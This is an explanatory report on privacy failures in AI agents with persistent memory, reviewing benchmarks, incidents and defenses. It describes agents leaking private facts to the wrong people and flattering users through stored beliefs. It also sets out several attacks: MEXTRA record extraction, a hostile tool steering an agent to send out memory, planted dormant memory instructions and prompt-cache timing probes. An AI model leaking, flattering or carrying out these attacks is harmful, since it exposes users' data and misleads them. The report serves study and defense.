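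Hu and colleagues tested a system with several users, using four models from late 2025 and 2026. In one version, an agent could see other users' preferences, each labelled with its owner, and had instructions not to apply them. Among the tasks that failed after the agent saw such preferences, about 3.4 percent failed because it had used somebody else's preference. Gemma 4 did worst, at 10.7 percent of its failed coding tasks. These figures count only cases that a model judged to be misuse three times in a row, and they are shares of failures, so they are not comparable with the rates for GPT-4o. They suggest that labels prevent most, but not all, of the confusion.

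### How much to share

To benefit from shared experience, a team has to decide which entries suit everyone. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) compares the options using current models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. Five simulated users worked with seven agents on programming, spreadsheet and similar tasks. Each user also had document preferences, such as a date format and section order, and stated them only in the first of three rounds. The table shows how many more tasks the agents passed in the later rounds than agents without memory did, and how often they still met the preferences.

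| Memory design | Gain in tasks passed (points) | Preferences met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 11 |
| Private to one user and one agent | 4.3 | 80 |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 11 |
| Entries sorted by audience, four versions | 12.8–16.3 | 80–90 |

The single store nearly tripled the gain from private memory but did not help with preferences. In the last design, MIXUA, one writer handles reusable lessons and another handles personal material, which can only go into its owner's memory. The software also determines whether a lesson is for one agent or all of them. Checks still found a user's preference in another user's memory 0.9 to 4.8 percent of the time, and each version cost roughly four to eleven times as much to run as no memory at all.

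Giving each user a private memory prevents most contamination, but people still exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines how a harmful influence passes between assistants with private memories through documents that their users create and share.

Shared stores also depend heavily on the quality of what goes into them. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, agents that shared experience lost 5.9 points, while agents that didn't share lost 1.5. Sharing then brought almost no benefit.

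The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that saving something to a shared store should never silently widen the group it applies to. MIXUA follows that rule for material it recognises as personal, such as a preferred date format. The analyst's definition of "last year" looks more like knowledge about the database, so MIXUA might well save it as a lesson for all users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no level between one user and all users. If a billing department agrees on how to count patients, the software must either save that method separately for each member or apply it to the whole hospital.

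## How does one customer's data reach another?

An agent's answer can be correct in every fact and still reveal another customer's data. The traveller's note about her medical need for an aisle seat, kept in the travel company's shared store, may reach another customer because the software searches too much of the database, mixes up two sessions or turns her case into a general lesson. Somebody may also extract it on purpose.

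### One database and a filter

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises how three makers keep their users apart. ChatGPT ties every memory to the user's account, and no other account can reach it. Business workspaces add a boundary around the organisation. Claude also keeps memories private to one account. Mem0 stores everybody's entries in the same database, labels them by user, agent, session and application, and leaves the filtering to developers. These descriptions come from the makers' own documentation, so they show what the products are designed to do.

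The filter is a small addition to the retrieval step R(q, M). If customer u sent the request q, the software searches only that customer's part of the store M:

R(q, M_u), where M_u = {m ∈ M : owner(m) = u}

In a shared database, only this restriction separates one customer's data from another's. A developer can leave it out in one of the several places where a program reads memory, or supply the wrong value for u. If the travel company's website sends the memory service "support" as the value of u for every visitor, the filter works as designed, but all the customers share one store.

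Neither mistake produces an error message. The agent still gives fluent, relevant answers, which may even seem better because the search has more entries to choose from. Because the search favours entries that resemble the request, the traveller's medical note is most likely to reach another customer asking about seats and a bad knee, who may take it for general advice.

### The boundary inside a customer's account

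*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such filters work on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Some of the researchers built MemClaw, so their unfavorable results are more credible than their favorable ones.

The researchers set up 24 agents in four teams, all inside one tenant. In each team, one agent saved two entries, one for the whole team and one for itself alone, each with a unique marker to identify it. All 24 agents then searched for all eight entries, making 192 attempts. In 28 attempts the agent was entitled to the entry, and the search failed to return it in four of them. In the other 164 the service should have withheld the entry, but the search returned it in 72 (43.9 percent).

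Margalit and colleagues describe the filter as partly effective and attribute the four misses to the way the search ranks entries. A simpler explanation also fits their totals: the search may have shown team entries to everyone in the tenant and private entries to nobody. Each of the four team entries was off limits to the 18 agents in the other teams, which makes 72 forbidden attempts, the same number that leaked. Each of the four private entries could be read only by its owner, which makes four permitted attempts, the same number that failed. This is only an inference from the totals, but ignoring one kind of label is a more familiar fault in a filter than working slightly more than half the time.

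In a second test on the same service, one agent saved 40 facts for its team, and two agents from outside the team searched for each fact. None of the 80 searches returned anything. The true leak rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, but chance cannot explain the gap between that and the first test's 43.9 percent. Both tests crossed team boundaries inside one tenant, and the researchers do not explain why their results differ. The difference presumably comes from how each test called the service.

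They also tried fetching entries by ID instead of searching. An agent whose permissions covered only its own team could read another team's entry this way. The service had identified the agent making the request, but the code that fetched the entry checked only the tenant. The operators fixed this a day after the measurement. In a repeat test, agents with the same limited permissions failed to read another team's entries in all 36 attempts, while agents with wider permissions succeeded in all 36 of theirs.

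According to Margalit and colleagues, MemClaw checks the tenant on every request and rejects anything that crosses between tenants. They expect that boundary to hold but did not test it, because all their agents belonged to one tenant.

The effect of a weak inner boundary depends on who the tenant is. If a company uses the service only for its own staff, the sales team may see finance notes. The travel company, however, is a single tenant of the memory service, and only the inner labels separate its travellers from each other. One traveller could read another's notes even if the memory service kept a promise that tenants never mix. A company that buys such a service therefore needs to know which boundary separates its own customers and whether anyone has tested it.

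### Mixed-up sessions and shared caches

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. ChatGPT had no memory feature then, but its servers kept recently used account data in a cache, a fast temporary store. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to the cache. Requests and replies travelled in order along shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive it, even if that request came from a different user. A change that morning had sharply increased cancellations.

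Nothing checked that a reply belonged to the user who received it. Besides exposing conversation titles, the fault may have shown some people the first message of a stranger's new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for about 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI then added a check that cached data matches the user who asked for it.

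A filter on the user's identifier would not have prevented this, because the software looked up the right person's data and then delivered it to the wrong person. The same fault could do more damage in an agent with memory, where the cached item might be a full description of someone's health, work and family.

Another kind of cache can leak information without showing anybody's text. To save computing time, a model provider may keep the processed form of a long prompt's opening and reuse it when another request begins with the same words, which makes the second reply faster. If customers share that cache, one of them can guess at another's prompt, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text.

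An attacker can use a shared prompt cache only to confirm guesses, so the attack works best on predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown name. Persistent memory makes the attack more relevant because assistants often load stored notes near the beginning of the prompt, the part that providers reuse. A separate cache for each customer would prevent the leak, but the provider would have to process the shared text again for each customer.

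### Lessons that carry private details

An operator may want its agent to learn from all its customers. Suppose the agent gets a traveller a free seat change and then saves a lesson about how customers recovering from knee surgery can get one on the Lisbon route. The software marks the entry as useful to everybody. When another customer asks about seats, the access checks all let the agent read the entry because it has no private owner. The failure happened earlier, when a model treated the traveller's surgery and route as general information.

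The other customer sees advice with no name attached, which is often harmless, but the advice can still reveal which customer it came from. For example, an agent that advises hotels might learn from one of them that summer prices on a small island are about to fall. If it passes this on to the only competing hotel on the island, that hotel will know the source.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested the judgement this step relies on. Its benchmark is based on contextual integrity, the view that privacy means that information flows only in ways allowed by the norms of the setting where it was shared. For example, an employee may tell the personnel department about a medical appointment, but a colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from ten to eleven.

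The benchmark has 265 invented workplace cases, such as assigning work or planning a patient's hospital discharge. Each fact in a case has two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for who may know it. The researchers wrote the cases so that an agent could always complete the task without revealing anything improper. They also told the models, in the strongest of several wordings, to put privacy first.

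The study compared a single agent that held everyone's information with a set of agents that each held one person's information and had to ask each other for the rest. The table covers six of the eight models. "Improper details" is the percentage of facts irrelevant to the decision that an agent passed on, either in its notes for the decision or in a message to another agent. "Wrong person" is the percentage of restricted facts that reached somebody who should not have them. Both measures count a fact if it leaked in at least one of three runs.

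| Model | One agent: improper details | One agent: tasks correct | Separate agents: improper details | Separate agents: wrong person | Separate agents: tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3 | 83.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8 | 73.7 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 59.3 |
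| Kimi K3 | 36.5 | 78.5 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0 | 65.6 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 51.9 |

The single agent has no "wrong person" column because everyone uses the same agent, and the researchers count every restricted fact it holds as exposed. Splitting the information reduced leaks for every model, but it also reduced the number of correct decisions. Part of the privacy gain came from agents sharing less.

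Whether a detail leaked depended more on the kind of detail than on the choice of model. When one GPT-5.6 Sol agent handled everything, it passed on only 0.2 percent of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7 percent of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9 percent of facts that merely looked relevant to the decision. Models are therefore good at leaving out unrelated personal facts but poor at separating a useful fact from the private circumstance that comes with it. A lesson drawn from a customer's case usually contains both the useful fact and the private circumstance.

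Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents persistent memory, with a private store for each agent and one store that all of them could read. Memory raised the share of needed facts that the agents gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. But restricted facts reached the wrong people in 36 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the wording of the privacy instruction, compared with 15 to 28 percent without memory. The agents sent each other fewer improper details in messages because they could look them up in the shared store.

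The cases involve cooperative colleagues with invented data, and each one stands alone, so the benchmark does not measure how often a lesson from one customer reaches the next. Reviewers agreed with the labels in 86.5 percent of cases on relevance and 80.6 percent on who may know a fact, so some of the counted errors are debatable. Despite these doubts, the error rates are too high to leave the decision to the model. Even MIXUA, whose software sorts entries by audience, sometimes put one user's preference in another user's memory, and an operator with a million customers could not accept that for medical details.

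### Extracting records on purpose

MEXTRA, an attack that Bo Wang, Weiyi He and colleagues published in 2025, needs only an ordinary user's access to an agent whose users share a memory store. The attacker asks a question that steers the memory search towards the records he wants and gets the model to repeat whatever the search returned. He repeats this with different subjects until he has collected many records. In a hospital agent like EHRAgent, he could recover what other staff had asked about their patients.

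The model works normally in this attack. The software puts other customers' records in its input, with no reliable indication that the person asking may not read them. This happens because the software does not filter the search by the user's identifier. If the search covers only M_u, an attacker who gets the model to repeat everything it receives will see only his own records. Gao and colleagues consider it impossible to extract other users' records by questioning where this separation works.

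Their own attack uses a tool and works even when accounts are properly separated. An agent booking a medical appointment may find the user's health conditions in memory and send them to the booking service because they seem relevant, though the user may never have agreed to this. A dishonest developer who controls such a tool can make it return text that leads the agent to send more details from memory, including in later conversations. The filter works throughout, since the agent retrieves only its own user's records, but the agent then sends those records out through the tool.

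In a simulated agent based on GPT-5-mini, with 200 stored records per test, this attack recovered 80.0 percent of the records when the user called the tool often and 47.0 percent when the user called it only 20 times. MEXTRA, adapted to work through a tool, recovered 3.0 percent, so the result depends heavily on designing the attack for this route. Gao and colleagues also tried their attack on two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, using Mem0 as the memory and only test data. When the user called the tool often, the attack recovered 53.0 percent of the records on Dify and 60.5 percent on Coze. When the user called it rarely and then started new conversations, the attack recovered 34.0 percent on Dify and 29.5 percent on Coze.

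The attacker first has to get somebody to connect their tool, which is a real obstacle. Once a popular agent includes it, the tool can collect records from many customers at once, and if it requires a login, it can link each record to a named person. The data reaches the attacker rather than other customers.

### Sage Copilot

Sage makes accounting software for small businesses, and its assistant, Sage Copilot, answers questions about a firm's accounts. The accounts are business records, not memories the assistant wrote, but it depends on the same check of whose data a request may return. Sage took Copilot offline in January 2025. IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025) records that customers in the UK and Ireland lost access to Copilot for about six hours on 13 January, but gives no cause.

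Landymore's *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records* repeats two versions of what happened, both given to the technology site The Register. According to an unnamed source, a customer asked for a list of recent invoices, and the assistant drew on other customers' accounts as well as the customer's own. Sage called it a "minor issue" that showed "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers, and said it had exposed no invoices.

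The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A list can contain names, dates and amounts taken from another firm's invoices without displaying an invoice. Sage's wording would then be accurate, even though the list could still expose that firm's customers and prices. Neither account identifies the check that failed. Either a search without a customer filter or a mixed-up session would produce what the source describes.

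The customer who asked for the list could recognise the problem at once, because a business knows its own invoices. Only early users had access to Sage Copilot at the time. Two weeks later, the company announced in *Sage Expands Access to Sage Copilot in the UK* (2025) that it would open the assistant to small businesses generally from March.

### Bank balances in Meta's Muse

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Reuters read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a fuller copy of the same story, describes several of these posts, in which employees reported receiving messages about childcare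 requests they had not made, products they had not ordered and bank balances that were not theirs.

In one post from November, an employee wrote that Muse had added a "bank update" to its regular messages about tides and fishing weather, with balances to the cent at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared he was seeing somebody else's balances. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* describes another case, in which Muse offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then acknowledged that it had drawn on a conversation that was probably not the employee's.

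Meta called the cases isolated incidents. Its spokesperson said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Some of the false messages contained invented Bitcoin balances. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was showing people other users' data or inventing it. Meta also said that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so the posts are poor evidence of how often customers see such messages.

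The employee could not tell whether the balances were invented or were real data from another account, because a model can make up a figure that is exact to the cent. He could tell only that the money was not his and, unlike Sage's customer, had no way to recognise whose it was. Muse's admission about the coffee table doesn't settle the question either, because a model can also invent an explanation. The evidence would be in Meta's records of what the software put into the model's input before each message. If the input contained the balances, somebody's data had reached the wrong account. Meta does not appear to have published such records.

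Meta says each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. That should keep one user's files away from another's agent, but it would not stop a service outside those machines from sending data to the wrong user, as ChatGPT's cache did in 2023.

### Keeping customers apart

The safest arrangement gives each customer a separate store. If a developer forgets to filter a query by customer, it can then return only one customer's entries, while in a shared database it could return every customer's. Separate stores cost more to run and maintain. An operator that keeps one database can encrypt each customer's entries with a different key, so that an entry fetched by mistake is unreadable. This works only if the software selects the key based on the customer's login, because a confused or manipulated agent could choose the wrong one.

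The software should also check permissions before the search ranks any entries. If it finds the closest few entries in the whole store and then removes the forbidden ones, forbidden entries may have filled every place, leaving the customer with no results. Every way of reaching an entry needs the same check, including a direct request by identification number. MemClaw's repaired version answers a forbidden request as if the entry did not exist, so the response does not reveal to the agent that it does.

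Instructing the model to protect private data is a weaker safeguard than enforcing limits in software. When Gao and colleagues told their agent not to send private data to tools, the share of records their attack recovered fell from 80.0 to 32.5 percent. Using a second model to check the tool's replies for hostile text reduced it only to 54.0 percent. They recommend that platforms sort records by sensitivity and let each tool receive only the kinds it needs, because hostile text cannot override a rule that the software enforces.

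An operator can test the separation between customers' memories with marker records, as Margalit and colleagues did. It saves a unique code in one test customer's memory, then logs in as another customer and tries every way of reading it. The test should also include some permitted reads, since a service that returns nothing to anybody would otherwise pass. Markers could also help with the question Reuters could not answer. A model is very unlikely to invent a long random code, so if one turns up in the wrong account, it almost certainly leaked. Markers are less useful for distilled lessons, because a model that rewrites a customer's case will probably drop the code and may keep the private detail.

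Strict separation stops customers from benefiting from one another's experience. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the share of correct decisions was 11.5 to 34.4 points lower for the six models in the table when each agent held only one person's information. New customers would lose most, since they have no history of their own. The travel company could keep some of the benefit by having an employee write general advice about seat changes from the airlines' published rules, without using the travellers' notes.

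## Can an agent leak between one person's own clients and roles?

Separate accounts keep one customer's notes away from another, but a lawyer, doctor, accountant or consultant may handle hundreds of cases from a single account. Suppose a lawyer defended a builder last year against a customer's claim over a leaking roof. The builder told her in confidence that he would pay up to £40,000 to settle, although his written offers stopped at £25,000, and her agent saved both figures. This year a homeowner wants to claim against the same builder, who lets the lawyer take the case on condition that she keeps what he told her confidential. When she asks the agent to draft a settlement letter, it searches its memory, finds last year's entry about the same builder and kind of claim, and proposes £40,000 in the draft.

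The software hasn't broken any access rules, because the lawyer owns both clients' notes. The draft doesn't mention the old case, so she may think the figure is the model's own estimate.

A personal assistant has the same problem with its owner's different roles, because it draws on one memory when it writes to colleagues, relatives and strangers on her behalf. It should mention the traveller's knee operation in a message to the airline, but probably not in one that reschedules a meeting with her manager.

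### When a remembered fact is out of place

Gupta and colleagues' benchmark is based on contextual integrity, a view of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article in the *Washington Law Review*. Under this view, a flow of information must fit the norms of the setting it came from. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists the five features that describe a flow, and the builder's figure can be checked against them.

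| Feature of the flow | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom it is about) | The builder | The builder |
| Sender | The builder | The lawyer's agent |
| Recipient | His lawyer | The homeowner, now his opponent |
| Type of information | The most he would pay | The most he would pay |
| Transmission principle (the terms) | In confidence, for his defence | For use against him |

The fact is the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and passing it on this way breaks the condition under which he shared it. Checking who owns the account does not detect any of these changes.

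The norms are not always so clear. The homeowner is paying for the lawyer's sense of what roof claims usually settle for, built up over many cases, but one former client's limit is confidential. If the agent stores "roof claims settle at around £40,000", the entry could be general expertise or one client's limit, depending on how many cases it is based on.

### Facts that slip into the wrong message

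In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how well models follow such norms when they write on a user's behalf. They created ten fictional people and had a language model invent about 147 stored facts for each, based on events such as a divorce or a promotion. The facts covered health, money, work, housing, legal trouble and relationships. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. On average, a task needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share.

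The researchers used GPT-5 to judge which facts were inappropriate. They had it play three types of people from privacy surveys, ranging from very protective to unconcerned, and counted a fact as inappropriate only when all three agreed. The violations are therefore fairly flagrant. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score.

Each model received all of a person's facts together with a task and wrote the message. A second model then checked which facts the message stated in full. The measure is a worst case:

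V = (1/|A|) × Σ max L(y, a), with the sum over every fact a in A

Here A is the set of facts that should stay out of at least one task. L is 1 if the answer y states the fact a and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over every answer to every task where a was inappropriate. A fact that leaks once counts as leaked, however often the model withheld it, so V can never fall as tasks accumulate. For GPT-5, V rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran every prompt five times, it reached 25.1 percent.

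If every fact had the same chance of leaking in each independent run, about 40 percent would have leaked at least once in five runs (1 − 0.904⁵). The observed figure is lower, which suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others rarely do. It is still far above the single-run rate of 9.6 percent, so a user who asks for a second draft may get a leak that the first did not contain.

Across the eight models, V with five runs ranged from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o was more cautious, but it included only 44 percent of the facts its tasks needed, compared with 58 percent for Qwen. Models usually found the right subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3 percent of those it should not have had. In another case, a model told a landlord about the user's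 suspended nursing licence.

The team also added more unsuitable facts while keeping the number of useful ones constant. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but its messages did not become more complete. Each new case a professional takes on adds facts that are unsuitable for all the others.

CIMemories counts a fact only if the message states it, so it would miss a letter in which the builder's limit only made the tone firmer. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) showed that replies can reveal facts they don't state. A trained program could infer some of the remembered health conditions and financial events from Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary replies much better than a judge that looked only for stated facts.

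### One practice, many patients

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a professional's caseload. It simulated an office assistant for a medical practice that handled about 4,000 messages, with 13 patients whose cases overlapped, and a similar assistant for a university registrar. No attacker was involved. In one example, which has the same form as the builder's case, the assistant stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the reply includes details from the first patient's record.

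After every 200 messages, the researchers froze the memory and asked the same 40 questions. They attributed a rule violation to memory only if an answer without memory didn't break the rule and they could trace the offending content to a stored entry. As the history grew, the rate of these violations rose to between 30 and 50 percent for designs that search widely and keep entries for a long time. It mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent for a design that kept only recent text.

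These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers picked questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run. The rates for randomly chosen questions were lower but showed the same upward trend. The rates also include other faults, such as outdated facts and unauthorized promises by the assistant. Shuffling the messages did not remove the trend, so what the assistant had accumulated mattered more than the order.

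Designs that often returned summaries tended to do worse than those that returned the original text. In one case, two authorised emails gave one employee's severance pay as £15,000 and another's as £25,000. The software summarised this as a range for European staff, and the assistant then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure nobody had written. The roof-claim entry could come about in the same way.

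Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that compares the names and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries before the model answers. It caught 97.0 percent of the violations in the medical practice and 98.4 percent at the registrar's office. Its combined accuracy scores imply that roughly half or more of its alarms were false. A busy practice might tolerate that if the software drops the entry instead of interrupting the doctor.

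Harmless entries can also reveal a secret when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 cases in which no single conversation reveals the secret. In one case, separate conversations mention a payment date, the name of a programme and what that programme is, which together show that the user is repaying rent arrears at a particular centre. The agent then gets an ordinary task, such as asking a letting agency about a change of date. Across six memory systems, the agent stated the full secret in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, despite an instruction not to volunteer private facts. The tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed few of the tasks properly, so a stronger one might do better or might connect the clues more often. Software that checks each entry for sensitive content as it is saved would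 find nothing to flag.

### Leakage between topics, and flattery

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what an assistant tells its user, not what it sends to third parties. In 200 of its cases, memories from one part of the user's life should not affect the answer to a question about another. In another 200, a stored belief might make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively, a problem the paper calls memory-induced sycophancy. For example, if a doctor once told an assistant that he distrusts a certain drug, the assistant may agree with him in every later case where the drug is an option. In the last 100 cases, a good answer needs the stored memories.

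The table gives failure rates in percent for six of the 18 models and the median of all 18.

| Model | Leakage between topics | Flattery | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
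| Median of 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The abstract gives the flattery median as 97 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 makes good use of memory and still leaks fairly little, so the two goals do not always conflict.

The median of 53 percent does not mean that half of ordinary answers leak, because the researchers used an automatic search to find memories and questions that made models fail, then had people check the results. They also ran each leakage and flattery case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. They regard the flattery cases as close to realistic use and the leakage cases as deliberately difficult, although the same search produced both. Replacing a case's memories with those of another case chosen at random cut the leakage rate by a factor of two to twelve, so memory did cause much of the leakage.

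When the user asked about somebody else, models often applied the user's own circumstances to that person, with an average failure rate of 45.1 percent. If an accountant's assistant knows that she dislikes debt, for example, it might carry that preference into the advice it drafts for a client.

### Newer models

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports PersistBench results for seven models, the newest of them Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leakage averaged 56.2 percent and flattery 96.5 percent. These averages are similar to the original ones, but five of the seven models were also in the original test, so the similarity is weak evidence about progress.

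Neither CIMemories nor PersistBench appears to have public results for the strongest models of late 2026. The best substitute is the workplace benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, in which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 still passed on many irrelevant details. *CI-Work*, a separate benchmark of workplace agents by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found violation rates of 15.8 to 50.9 percent for leading models. These benchmarks count different things, but none provides evidence that more capable models have solved the problem.

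Training a model specifically to prevent these leaks may do more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked about 26 percent of CIMemories facts after 48 tasks, while a specially trained version stayed below 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can lead it to share remembered facts where they do not belong. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work would therefore need to test it again for leaks.

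### Deciding who will read the answer first

Liu's proposal in August 2026 takes the decision away from the model. Whenever the agent saves an entry, the software records its audience, meaning everybody who was in the conversation at the time. Before each new answer, the software reads from the messaging service who is taking part now, and it loads an entry only if all of those people belong to its audience:

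V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

Here V(C) is the set of people in the current conversation C, Aud(m) is the audience of entry m, and ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the traveller, her sister and her manager share a group chat about a trip. The audience for anything she says there is all three of them, so the agent may recall it later in a chat between just her and her manager. The audience for something she told the agent in a chat with her sister is only the two of them, so the software will not load it while the manager is present. If the software cannot determine who is present, it loads only public entries.

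The model cannot reveal an entry it never received, whatever someone asks. In Liu's 79 simulated situations, no forbidden entry reached the model. The rule guarantees this result when the code applies it correctly, so the test confirms that the code worked but gives little evidence of how well the idea suits real conversations.

A follow-up paper, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), extended the rule to entries that the software derives from other entries. If the software merges two notes into one summary, only people in both notes' audiences may see the summary. An entry's audience can grow only through an explicit decision about that entry.

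The rule does not help the lawyer in the example. She is alone with her agent when she asks for the draft, so V(C) contains only her. She belongs to the audience of every entry she has saved, so the builder's £40,000 still loads. To keep it out, the software would have to count the letter's intended readers as present from the start. The figure would then not load, because the homeowner was not in the conversation it came from. The lawyer's private notes on the homeowner's strategy would also stay out unless she released them one by one.

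As Liu acknowledges, the rule uses only the recipient, one of the five features in the table above. If the manager is also a friend, something the traveller told him about her health over dinner could come up when they discuss her workload, because he is the recipient in both settings.

### Discretion, projects and temporary chats

An instruction to be discreet is much easier to add than an audience rule. Hannoon and colleagues tested such an instruction and two other simple changes on the PersistBench cases. The figures are average failure rates in percent. The figure for headings alone is the baseline minus the average reduction they report.

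| How the model receives the memories | Leakage between topics | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| List, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Only memories that closely match the request | 24.4 | 71.3 |
| Sorted under headings such as health or work | about 47 | 20.7 |
| Headings and the instruction together | 25.4 | 30.7 |

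The instruction halves leakage, but more than a quarter of the difficult cases still fail. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same trade-off with GPT-5, where more cautious wording reduced both the violations and the useful facts. Sorting memories under headings gave a modest improvement with no measured loss, but it had almost no effect on flattery, which stayed at around 95 percent.

Software with project-limited memory saves each entry in the project where it arose and searches only that project, as Claude Code does with its memory file for each programming project. If the lawyer had opened one project for the builder and another for the homeowner, the £40,000 would have stayed in the first. This suits professional work better than the audience rule, because it keeps cases separate even when the lawyer is the only person in the conversation. However, it relies on her to open the right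 project every time. It also doesn't restrict how information is reused within a project, so a client's medical history could still turn up in a letter to the client's landlord.

A temporary chat, which neither loads stored memories nor saves new ones, is the strictest choice. MemJoin's control condition, in which the model had no history, approximates this. The model never revealed the secret, but it refused all or part of 53.1 percent of requests, compared with 5.6 to 10.0 percent when it had memories. Its helpfulness score fell to 0.94 out of 3, from around 1.7 or 1.8. A temporary chat suits a single sensitive question better than a case that runs for months.

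### What walls cost in continuity

People turn memory on so they don't have to repeat themselves, and strictly separating memory by project means they have to repeat some things. The lawyer would have to tell the agent in each project that she prefers short letters and how her firm words its deadlines.

Liu's follow-up measured a similar loss in 10,000 computer-generated histories with several participants. Recall, the share of relevant and permitted entries that a search placed among its first five results, was 0.740 when memory was walled off by session and 0.972 under the audience rule. Session walls lost entries that the person was entitled to, such as something said in a group and needed later in private. Project walls should lose less, because a project is wider than a session. On three existing sets of test conversations, all the methods had equal recall, but those sets do not record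 who may know what. The loss therefore depends on how often a question needs something from another conversation, and Liu deliberately built that need into the generated histories.

Having no walls gave the worst recall, 0.674. Similar facts about other people took up places among the five results and pushed out the right ones. On one type of question, recall fell from 0.974 without such facts to 0.616 with eight of them. This weakens the objection for anyone with many similar cases. Even apart from privacy, a doctor with forty diabetic patients may get better answers from a search that covers only the patient in front of her.

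General habits are still hard to handle because they are useful in every project. Following MIXUA, which sends reusable lessons and personal material to different stores, an agent could keep habits in a small store that every project can read. But a model sorting the entries might put "roof claims settle at around £40,000" in that store as a general lesson. Under Liu's rule, only an explicit decision can widen an entry's audience, so the choice would be the lawyer's. She could quickly approve sharing her preference for short letters, but deciding about every note from hundreds of cases would take far longer, and she might well start approving them without reading them.

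## What stops, finds and removes a planted memory?

Separating memory by client and project doesn't stop a false note stored in the victim's own memory. The swindler's address is saved as the travel agency's in the traveller's memory, where her agent is supposed to look. A defense can act when the agent saves the address, retrieves it or uses it, and each option has different drawbacks.

### Saving less

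The bluntest defense is for the software to store only what the user typed. It drops the agent's replies and everything its tools returned, so the swindler's email never reaches the memory store. Piet and colleagues tested this against the Trojan Hippo attack, in which a planted instruction stays dormant until a sensitive subject comes up. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack's success rate after 100 ordinary sessions fell from 80–100 percent to 5–10 percent, and on GPT-5-mini it fell to zero. They could not apply the rule to an agent that edits its own list of notes, because that agent decides what counts as the user's words, and repeated instructions did not make it reliable.

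The summary buttons that Microsoft found would get past this rule, because they put a company's request into the user's own message. The rule also makes the agent forget its own work, so if it recommended a plant for the garden last week, it cannot name it this week.

A narrower rule blocks saves to memory only after the agent has read something an outsider could have written. Once the agent opens the inbox, the software skips every save until the session ends. This cut the attack's success rate to 0–5 percent on both models and all four memory designs. But if the traveller mentions her trip budget while the agent is going through her mail, the agent will not remember it in later sessions.

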